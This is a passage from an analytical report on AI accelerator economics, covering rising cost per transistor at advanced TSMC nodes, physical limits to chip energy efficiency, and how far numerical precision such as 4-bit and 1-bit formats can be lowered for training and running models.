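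- 1.3 times from N5 to N3E, for a typical chip
- 1.15 times from N3 to N2
- 1.07 to 1.10 times from N2 to A16

Starting from Bajarin's $5.40, that gives about $8.60 per billion transistors at A16, which is within his range. The cost would reach $11 only if yields were also about a fifth lower.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Very little public data supports these cost estimates. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) summarises a 2015 conference talk in which Greg Yeric of ARM pointed out that all the charts then showing rising transistor costs came from one model by the consultancy IBS. Foundries, the companies that make chips for others, don't publish price lists. The evidence has a similar weakness today, since the $30,000 and $45,000 figures in HWCooling's article both come from the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price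 hike*, which also relies on China Times, puts an N3 wafer at about $18,500, which would make an N2 transistor about 40% more expensive than an N3 one.

Yeric also thought that forecasters relied too much on early data from new nodes and underestimated how much yields improve with volume. Higher volume also spreads design costs over more chips. HWCooling puts the cost of developing an N2 chip at up to $725 million, which is prohibitive for a product that sells in small numbers but adds at most $145 per unit for an accelerator that sells five million.

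A wafer price also includes the foundry's profit. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. If its costs stayed the same, returning to the earlier margin would lower its average prices by about a fifth. Part of the rise in cost per transistor may therefore come from strong demand and a lack of competitors, and may not last.

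But higher profits probably don't explain all of it. TSMC expects N2 to reduce its overall gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, which suggests that N2 wafers are expensive to make even relative to their higher price. Bajarin's estimates of factory costs, which exclude TSMC's profit, also show an increase. The capital needed for each wafer rose by a factor of about 1.8 from N5 to N2, while density rose by a factor of about 1.5, so the capital cost per transistor rose by about a fifth.

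Inflation also makes the rise look larger. Hutcheson notes that inflation of 4% a year adds 8.2% to costs over two years, so transistors become more expensive in nominal dollars if density rises by only 7%. In the inflation-adjusted dollars used for price-performance, the same transistors would be about 6.5% cheaper. He later makes the more relevant claim, in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025), that growing manufacturing complexity is raising wafer costs faster than density is rising.

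Holt, then head of manufacturing at Intel, claimed in 2016 that the cost per transistor was still falling at its historical rate. He accepted that the cost per unit area of silicon was rising faster than before, but said that Intel had compensated with unusually large gains in density. His claim deserves some weight because Intel had cost data that outsiders lacked, but it covers nodes only down to 14 nm, and Intel's next node arrived years late. The claim doesn't conflict with Bajarin's estimates, which start at the later N5 node.

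The evidence that cost per transistor is rising at N2 and A16 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stopped falling entirely at 28 nm. Prices are also rising within existing nodes. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported that TSMC planned to raise base prices on advanced nodes by 5–10% in 2027 and charge a further 10–15% for extra capacity. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that TSMC and other foundries had begun notifying Taiwanese chip designers of price increases of 10% to more than 20%.

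### What the roadmaps promise

TSMC says that developing a node and bringing it into mass production takes five to seven years, so it has already planned the nodes that will make chips in the early 2030s. They bring modest gains in density:

| TSMC node | Planned production | Density |
|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | 1.02–1.03× an earlier version of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | close to 1.2× N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | about 1.06× A14, from 6% less area |
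| A12 | 2029 | no figure; adds backside power to A14 |

TSMC (2026) announced the A13, A12 and N2U nodes in April. From N2 to A13, density rises by a factor of about 1.28 in roughly four years, or 1.06 a year. Dean's price-performance forecast assumed a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year, so TSMC's planned rate for the rest of the decade is below his range.

The Belgian research institute imec looks further ahead. Its 2026 roadmap gives two dimensions for each node: the spacing between transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block of logic from which designers build a chip. Multiplying the two gives an approximate area for a unit of logic. The table uses the dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column shows how expensive a wafer could become before a transistor cost more than it does at N2:

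| imec node | Year | Gate spacing × cell height (nm) | Logic density relative to N2 | Break-even wafer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 × 132 | 1.0× | $30,000 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2× | $37,000 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.5× | $46,000 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9× | $57,000 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2.4× | $71,000 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2× | $97,000 |

Logic density would grow by a little under 10% a year, near the bottom of Dean's range, and a whole chip would gain less if its memory shrank more slowly. Most new nodes increase density by about 25%. Transistors would therefore become about 4% cheaper per node if wafer prices rose 20% each time, but 20% more expensive if wafer prices rose 50%, as is rumoured for N2 and A16. At $45,000 a wafer, A16 would already be far above its break-even price of about $32,500, at which its transistors would cost the same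 as the previous node's.

The gate spacing stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, so nearly all the later gains come from shorter cells. Imec expects manufacturers to shorten them by adopting the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which normally sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on the other, so a cell needs less area even if the transistors don't shrink.

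CFETs are also harder to make. In September 2026, imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* described two ways to make them. The monolithic method builds both transistors in a single sequence, which requires cutting and filling very tall, narrow structures. The sequential method makes the top and bottom transistors separately, so each step is simpler, but it repeats some critical steps and requires turning the wafer over twice. With the monolithic method, which imec thinks could reach production sooner, a new way of connecting the bottom transistors raised the share of those transistors that survived from 45% to 85%. That is a big improvement for a laboratory, but still far below what a die with 100 billion transistors needs.

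imec expects CFETs to appear most likely from A7 onwards, or about 2033, and says that some manufacturers may continue with today's transistors at that node. It gives no wafer prices. Building two layers of transistors adds steps, and the roadmap doesn't show whether the extra density will pay for them. It is good evidence that density can keep rising through the 2030s, but very weak evidence that transistors will get cheaper.

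### How much this matters for accelerators

Logic silicon is a surprisingly small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share of manufacturing cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
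| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |

Nvidia's chief executive has said that a Blackwell GPU would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, so logic silicon is 2–3% of the price. The part of the price above the $6,400 production cost covers Nvidia's research, software, other expenses and profit. The cost estimates are uncertain, particularly for packaging losses, which Epoch AI puts at $420 to $1,700, but an analyst at Raymond James independently estimated a total of about $6,000. The B200's cost breakdown is typical of AI chips. Across those designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that logic accounted for 13% of spending on components in late 2025, and memory for 63%.

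If the cost per transistor doubled, as in Bajarin's model, and the B200 kept the same number of transistors, its logic dies would cost $1,800 instead of $900. Faulty packages would also waste silicon that costs more, so the chip's total production cost would rise by about $1,100, or 18%.

The effect on buyers depends on how Nvidia sets its prices. If it passed on only the extra $1,100, a $35,000 chip would become about 3% more expensive. If it raised the price in proportion to its costs, the increase would be 18%. A GB200 rack costs $54,000 per GPU, so adding $1,100 per GPU would make it only 2% more expensive. A 25% rise in wafer prices, the most that Shilov reported for 2027, would add less than $300 to the cost of each B200.

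AI companies keep buying chips from the newest nodes because those chips use less power. A14 should use 25–30% less power than N2 at the same speed. For a data centre with a fixed power supply, that saving is worth far more than a few hundred dollars of silicon per chip.

Price-performance could rise without cheaper transistors. TSMC makes the H100 and the B200 on similar versions of N5. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, or 2.6 times as many. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so performance per transistor is about the same. Nvidia mostly offered more silicon per dollar, which it could afford to do because silicon was such a small part of the price.

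That can't continue indefinitely. If the work done by each transistor stopped improving, faster chips would need proportionally more transistors, and the silicon would take up more and more of a $35,000 price:

| Growth in price-performance | Logic cost after ten years, at today's cost per transistor | Logic cost if cost per transistor doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× a year | $5,600 | $11,000 |
| 1.3× a year | $12,000 | $25,000 |
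| 1.4× a year | $26,000 | $52,000 |
| 1.4× a year, of which better design supplies 1.1× | $10,000 | $20,000 |

With growth of 1.2 times a year, most of the price would still be available for memory, packaging and everything else even if transistor costs doubled. At 1.4 times, the silicon alone would cost more than the whole chip does now. The last row uses Dean's estimate of how much chip design improved speed per transistor in the past. Under that estimate, growth of 1.4 times a year is possible only if Nvidia accepts much lower margins or the other components become much cheaper. Expensive transistors are therefore a minor problem for accelerators in the 2020s, but could become a serious one in the 2030s unless designers get considerably more arithmetic out of each transistor.

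## Performance per watt and its physical limits

The energy savings that make expensive new nodes worth buying have shrunk with each node, mainly because chips can no longer run at much lower voltages.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A digital chip represents bits as electric charge on its transistors and wires. Each time one of them charges and discharges, the chip turns a fixed amount of energy into heat:

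**energy = capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance is the charge that a transistor or wire holds per volt. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the capacitance of wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, roughly what chips use today, sending one bit along 1.5 millimetres of wire takes about 0.15 picojoules, about as much energy as an entire 16-bit operation.

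At that rate, arithmetic uses only about 150 of an H100's 700 watts when the chip runs at peak speed. Most of the rest goes to moving data and controlling the work. Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design could waste 520 watts this way, but FinFETs, whose gate wraps around a raised channel, reduce the loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

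The usual reference for the high energy cost of reading memory is a table from a conference talk by Horowitz (2014), an engineer at Stanford:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read from the register file, the storage nearest the arithmetic | 6 |
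| Read from the first, second or third level of cache | 10, 20 or 100 |
| Fetch and manage one instruction on a general-purpose processor | 20–40 |
| Read from DRAM outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

Reading from off-chip memory takes at least 1,200 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. But the table describes 45 nm chips from the late 2000s, so its absolute values are now much too high. A whole H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, less than the table gives for the multiplication alone.

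Google engineers later updated the figures to 7 nm and found an average improvement of only 2.6-fold, according to the chip design software company Cadence. Multipliers improved 2.1- to 3.2-fold and wires less than twofold, according to a summary by kevins981 (2021), *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. DRAM access improved 6.3-fold, largely because of HBM.

With those changes, a memory access uses about as much energy as 400 to 600 multiplications. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a 16-bit number at 5 picojoules per bit takes 80 picojoules, also about 500 times the energy of an operation. So a chip has to use each number about 500 times before arithmetic takes as much energy as fetching. According to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), Google's TPUs pass numbers through a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, which reuses each number more than 100 times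 and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

### Why voltage stopped falling

Under Dennard scaling, each new node made transistors about 0.7 times as long and wide and lowered the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance fell to 0.7 times its old value and the square of the voltage to about half, so each switch took 0.34 times as much energy. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink lowers the energy only to 0.7 times its old value. In a conference talk, Borkar (2013) showed supply voltage staying almost flat from 45 nm to 5 nm.

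A transistor doesn't switch off abruptly, which limits how far its operating voltage can be lowered. At room temperature, lowering the voltage on its gate by 60 millivolts reduces the current by a factor of ten at best. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that a practical chip needs about 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 volts to drive enough current when on. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would be only four times its "off" current, too small a difference for reliable logic.

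Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve the switching energy. Once chips reach 0.5 volts, further savings have to come from smaller capacitances or from switching fewer transistors and wires per operation.

### How fast efficiency has improved

Efficiency has kept improving, but estimates of the rate vary a lot. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI to collect several of them:

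| Hardware | Growth in performance per watt per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general, 1950–2000 | 1.55× | 1.6 years |
| Computers in general, since 2000 | 1.30× | 2.6 years |
| 47 GPUs, 2010–2023 | 1.26× | 3.0 years |
| Nine widely used AI chips since 2019 | 1.40× | 2.1 years |

The last estimate has a wide confidence interval, 30–60% a year, because it uses so few chips. For complete AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate for top Nvidia GPUs is higher, at 55% a year, partly because it includes the one-time jump from Tensor Cores.

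In its newest statement, from November 2026, Epoch AI says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and double in efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures conflict, because 40% annual growth means doubling every 2.1 years, as Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implied, while doubling every 2.7 years means 29% annual growth. The slower rate fits Epoch AI's own example better. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, which is growth of about 30% a year.

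Rubin is the latest chip to compare with Dean's forecast. Nvidia lists its speed per chip as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers. The 16-bit speed is a third below what Dean expected. Nvidia first announced a power rating of 1.8 kilowatts, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kilowatts, from an unofficial source.

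| Peak operations per joule, in trillions | GB200 | Rubin at 1.8 kW | Rubin at 2.3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit | 4.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit | 8.3 | 19 | 15 |

Rubin is about twice as efficient as the GB200 on 8- and 4-bit numbers, but hardly better, and possibly worse, on 16-bit ones. Over the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and 16-bit efficiency by only 1.05 to 1.1.

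Results for running models are better. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared early tests of a pre-production Rubin rack with the GB300. Rubin generated about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. Google says its 2026 TPUs have twice the performance per watt of Ironwood (ITPro, *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*).

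Growth of about 1.3 times a year therefore looks like a better basis for forecasts than 1.4. It is also somewhat slower than most estimates of growth in price-performance.

### How far physics allows efficiency to rise

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified the lowest limit on a conventional computer's energy use. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly, since an AND gate turns two inputs into one output and discards the information needed to recover them.

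Real transistors can't get very close to that minimum, because random heat would flip bits too often. Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all current processors. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires and gave each input a range:

| Input | Range at the limit | Recent chips |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more per logic gate |
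| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | – |
| Wire charged per transistor | 12.5–190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2–2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | 0.7 volts |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, with about a tenth of them switching at any time. Sampling from all the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

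Rubin has used up only a little of that room:

| Limit | Room above Rubin | Years to reach it at 1.3× a year | Years at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, 4-bit | 240–310× | 21–22 | 16–17 |
| Central estimate, 16-bit | 130–170× | 19–20 | 14–15 |
| One standard deviation lower, 16-bit | 26–33× | 12–13 | 10 |

On the central estimate, efficiency could grow at its past rate until about 2040 or later, but on the lower estimate, growth would end in the second half of the 2030s. It would probably slow before then, since the easiest savings tend to come first.

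The central estimate also looks optimistic for a practical chip. Ho and colleagues use a voltage range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.24 volts, half the practical minimum they cite. Raising it to 0.5 volts, with the other inputs at their midpoints, would multiply the energy per operation by about 2.6. Ho and colleagues also count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, although reading memory uses a large share of a real chip's energy.

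The limit applies only to conventional digital chips, not to analog or in-memory computing, optical links or reversible circuits. Reversible circuits recover the energy stored in transistors instead of turning it into heat. They could in principle beat even Landauer's limit, but they would require very different designs.

Manufacturing alone won't bring chips near these limits by the late 2030s. The 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projects that gate spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nm by 2037 and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion, their energy use will fall only by a factor of about 1.7. TSMC plans faster gains, with A14 using 25–30% less power than N2. Spread over about three years, that improves efficiency by 10–13% a year.

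To keep up growth of 1.3 times a year, designers would have to supply another factor of nearly 1.2. They have some room. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. But a programmable chip needs some of that overhead, and removing the rest would be a one-time gain. Shorter number formats could also save energy.

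### When a watt is worth more than its electricity

Where power is cheap, four years of electricity for an H100 cost even less than the $4,400 estimated earlier. At 1.4 kilowatts and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is

1.4 kW × 35,000 hours × $0.06 ≈ $2,900

or about 6% of the $49,000 all-in cost. Doubling the chip's efficiency would save less than $1,500, or about 3% of the hardware cost. Electricity is just as minor for newer chips. Ibarra and colleagues put the total cost of owning a Rubin processor at $3.57 an hour, and 2.5 kilowatts at 6 cents costs 15 cents, or 4% of that.

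Efficiency is worth much more at a site with a fixed power supply. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre of its own design can run 40,000 Rubin processors, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Bernstein's figures imply 3.9 kilowatts each, perhaps because Nvidia assumes the chips will rarely all draw full power at once. Depending on which figure is right, replacing H100s with Rubin would give a site 3.4 to 5.2 times as much 8-bit computing from the same grid connection, but only 1.5 to 2.4 times as much at 16-bit.

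Data centres can also save power outside the chips, but each of these savings can be made only once. GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. EPRI estimates that removing all server overhead would save as much power as two to three years of progress in chips. Cooling and other building loads offer less, at most 9% of total power at Google's data centres and about 20% at less efficient ones.

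It is unclear how often power will be the limit. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a shortage of grid connections has delayed AI data centres, but expects that companies that can afford the chips will also find power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. Training a frontier model could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest US power plant generates (about 7 gigawatts), but developers could spread the work over several sites. If spending levels off, demand for power should grow more slowly and the shortage should ease.

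But over a longer period, efficiency limits how cheap computing can become. At today's efficiency, even free chips would make an operation only about 18 times cheaper, because the owner would still have to pay for electricity. Growth in price-performance of 1.4 times a year would pass that point within nine years. The table shows how much electricity would cost for every $100 of hardware after ten years of such growth, starting from today's $6:

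| Growth in performance per watt | Electricity per $100 of hardware |
|---|---|
| None | $174 |
| 1.2× a year | $28 |
| 1.3× a year | $13 |
| 1.4× a year | $6 |

If performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, electricity would remain a modest expense through most of the 2030s. If it grows by a factor of 1.2, electricity would make up more than a fifth of the combined cost, and cheaper chips would lower the cost of training noticeably less.

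## How far numerical precision can be lowered

According to Bill Dally, shorter number formats have increased GPU speed more than any other change. Nvidia's newest chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, so the remaining gain depends on whether developers can train good models in 4 bits and whether even shorter formats work.

### What the bits do

A floating-point number has three parts. The sign bit makes it positive or negative, the exponent sets its size as a power of two, and the mantissa holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas, each with a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. Every bit of one mantissa has to meet every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the mantissa's length:

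| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Bit products per multiplication | Bits to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 32 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 16 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 16 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |

The area and energy of a multiplier roughly follow the fourth column, but the rest of the chip saves much less. Memory traffic falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Tensor Cores add up their products in higher precision whatever the input format, so the adders shrink less than the multipliers. At 4 bits the multiplier is already so small that shrinking it further would save very little.

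Peak speed has therefore roughly doubled with each halving, not quadrupled:

| Step | First Nvidia data-centre GPU with it | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 16 bits | P100 (2016) | 2× |
| 16 to 8 bits, floating point | H100 (2022) | 2× |
| 8 to 4 bits, floating point | GB200 (2024) | 2× (3× on the GB300) |

Halving numerical precision three times in eight years made chips eight times as fast, an average growth factor of 1.3 a year. If the two remaining halvings each doubled the speed again, chips would become four times as fast, an average factor of 1.15 a year over a decade.

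### How 4-bit numbers share a scale factor

Ignoring its sign, a 4-bit floating-point number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is 12 times the smallest nonzero value, compared with about 230,000 times for the 8-bit format in the table. Chips compensate for this narrow range with block scaling, in which a group of neighbouring numbers shares one scale factor. The scale factor is usually the largest number in the block divided by 6.

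Take a block of four numbers whose largest is 0.75, which gives a scale of 0.125:

| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest 4-bit value | Multiplied back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | none |
| −0.27 | −2.16 | −2 | −0.25 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

One unusually large number can make the other numbers in a block much less accurate. If this block also contained a 12, the scale would be 2, so 0.75 would become 1 and the other three numbers would become 0. Smaller blocks limit the error to fewer numbers but need more storage. With an 8-bit scale, the original four numbers take 24 bits, or 6 bits each.

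Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 numbers, which comes to 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, an industry format, uses blocks of 32 and needs only 4.25 bits, but it restricts each block's scale to powers of two, which sometimes leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a study by Nvidia, compared the two on a model with 8 billion weights and found that MXFP4 needed 36% more training text to reach the same quality.

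### Running models in 4 bits

Running a finished model in fewer bits is much easier than training one that way, because the rounding happens once and its errors can't build up over thousands of updates. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion weights, which were rounded to between 3 and 8 bits while the inputs stayed at 16. For a given total number of bits, 4-bit weights almost always gave the best accuracy, so a model with 60 billion 4-bit weights would usually beat one with 30 billion 8-bit weights. This study is the basis for Dettmers's view that the best low-bit formats have already been found.

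Newer models lose very little accuracy in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's open models, compares Super in 16-bit and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions. Across 13 of the report's benchmarks, the 4-bit version scored 0.2 points lower on average, with individual results ranging from 2.4 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

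Going lower is still experimental. *Few Bits, One Law* (Yi, Elgamal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that uses 2 bits for weights, 4 for activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and 2 for the key-value cache. The method continues training the models with the rounding switched on to help them adapt to it. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 14 times lower than with rival methods at the same precision. But a gap that large suggests that some of the rival methods had failed, and it doesn't show that the compressed models perform as well as the originals.

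### Why training needs more care

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. These values, called gradients, vary greatly in size, so a 4-bit format can round many of the small ones to zero. Ordinary rounding can also push gradients consistently in one direction, and that bias adds up over a long training run.

Developers reduce the bias with stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two nearest values at random. A gradient of 0.8 becomes 1 60% of the time and 0.5 the other 40%, so on average it is still 0.8. Developers also spread out large values by multiplying blocks of numbers by a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones, called a Hadamard transform. This turns the block (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which 4-bit numbers can represent exactly. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves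 the product unchanged.

Some layers need more than 4 bits even with these methods. Nvidia's study found that training failed when all the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, used 4-bit numbers. The last few layers caused the failure, because they need more range and finer steps than the format provides. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), the best 4-bit method tested ended with a loss (the error that training minimises) 0.59% higher than with 16-bit training. Without higher precision in the last four layers, the gap grew to 0.91%, a bigger increase than removing stochastic rounding or the Hadamard transform caused.

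### Results of 4-bit training

In a 2025 study, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 4 bits for 84% of the linear layers, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics but scored almost 3 points lower on coding.

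Nvidia has since trained much larger models this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the next, which has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of what 100,000 H100s can perform in three and a half months.

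For comparison, Nvidia took copies of Ultra at three points in the run and continued training them in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second Ultra entirely in 16 bits. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This probably understates the gap, since the copies had already done most of their training in 4 bits. Ultra also became unstable late in the run, but switching to 16 bits didn't help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

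In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best features of several methods and tested them on two smaller models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Most of these researchers also work at Nvidia.

| Model | Final loss gap to 16 bits, Nvidia's 2025 method | Final loss gap, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, all used for every token | about 1.4% | under 1.2% |
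| 32 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | about 1.2% | under 0.81% |

Even with the combined method, the 8-billion-weight model broke down after about 300 billion tokens of training when all its layers used 4 bits. Weaker methods often looked better early on, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Short experiments don't reliably show whether a 4-bit method will work in a long training run.

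Closing even these small gaps can take a lot of extra training. In the comparison of the two 4-bit formats, training on 36% more text made up for a difference in loss of about 1 percentage point. At that rate, closing Ultra's gap of about 0.3% would take 10% more training. The true figure is probably higher, because extra text helps less in a run that is already 20 times as long. If the benefit of extra text fades at a typical rate, Ultra would need about 35% more training. Developers can avoid part of this extra training by switching to higher precision near the end of the run. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) also warns that replacing 8-bit arithmetic with MXFP4 can increase the number of tokens a model needs.

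### Whether larger models need more precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to find the number of bits that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that rounding had much the same effect as removing some of the model's weights, or parameters:

**effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))³**

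Here γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention cache separately. The formula flattens as bits increase, so going from 16 bits to 8 does little harm and going from 4 to 2 does a lot. Assuming the compute needed for arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, Kumar and colleagues found that 7 or 8 bits was best at any compute budget. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

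Their exact optimum is now doubtful because they rounded numbers only in the forward pass, mostly used integers, and didn't have the block scaling and rounding methods that later made 4-bit training work. But their finding that losses grow quickly at very low precision fits the newer results.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that 4-bit training has a greater problem, which is that part of the damage doesn't shrink as models grow. In the paper's example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but the format can store only whole numbers. Training makes the stored weight cycle through 1, 0, 0, 0, so its average error stays above the lowest achievable level however long the run lasts. This fixed error matters more in large models, where the other sources of error are small.

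Kim and colleagues fitted their formula to 375 training runs, and it predicted the losses of larger models and longer runs better than an earlier formula did. Most of the added loss from low precision came from the forward pass. In one model with 430 million weights, using 4-bit numbers in the forward pass alone raised the loss by 0.94%, while the best 4-bit method for the backward pass raised it by 0.32%. So 4 bits works fairly well for gradients, but only with special treatment.

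If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, then under the formula, 8 bits throughout is the best choice for any run above about 5 × 10²² operations. Ultra used more than 100 times that many. Its success shows that 4-bit training can be stable at that size, but there is no matching 8-bit run to show whether 4 bits was more efficient. The largest run used to derive the formula had only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so applying it to frontier models means extrapolating more than a millionfold. It is therefore still unclear whether 4-bit training is more efficient than 8-bit at the frontier.

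### Ternary and one-bit models

Some researchers train models whose weights can take only three values (−1, 0 and 1) or two. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, compared three models whose weights all take up about 7.8 gigabytes:

| | 4 billion 16-bit weights | 12 billion 4-bit weights | 31 billion 1-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
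| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of 12 benchmarks. However, all three trained on 150 billion tokens, so the 1-bit model used about 2.6 times as much training compute as the 4-bit one. Comparing models of equal quality is more useful for estimating costs. Maskey and colleagues fitted a formula like Kumar's, without the cube because they rounded only the weights. It implies the following:

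| Weights | Stored bits per weight, with scale factors | Parameters needed to match a 16-bit model | Weight memory compared with the 16-bit model |
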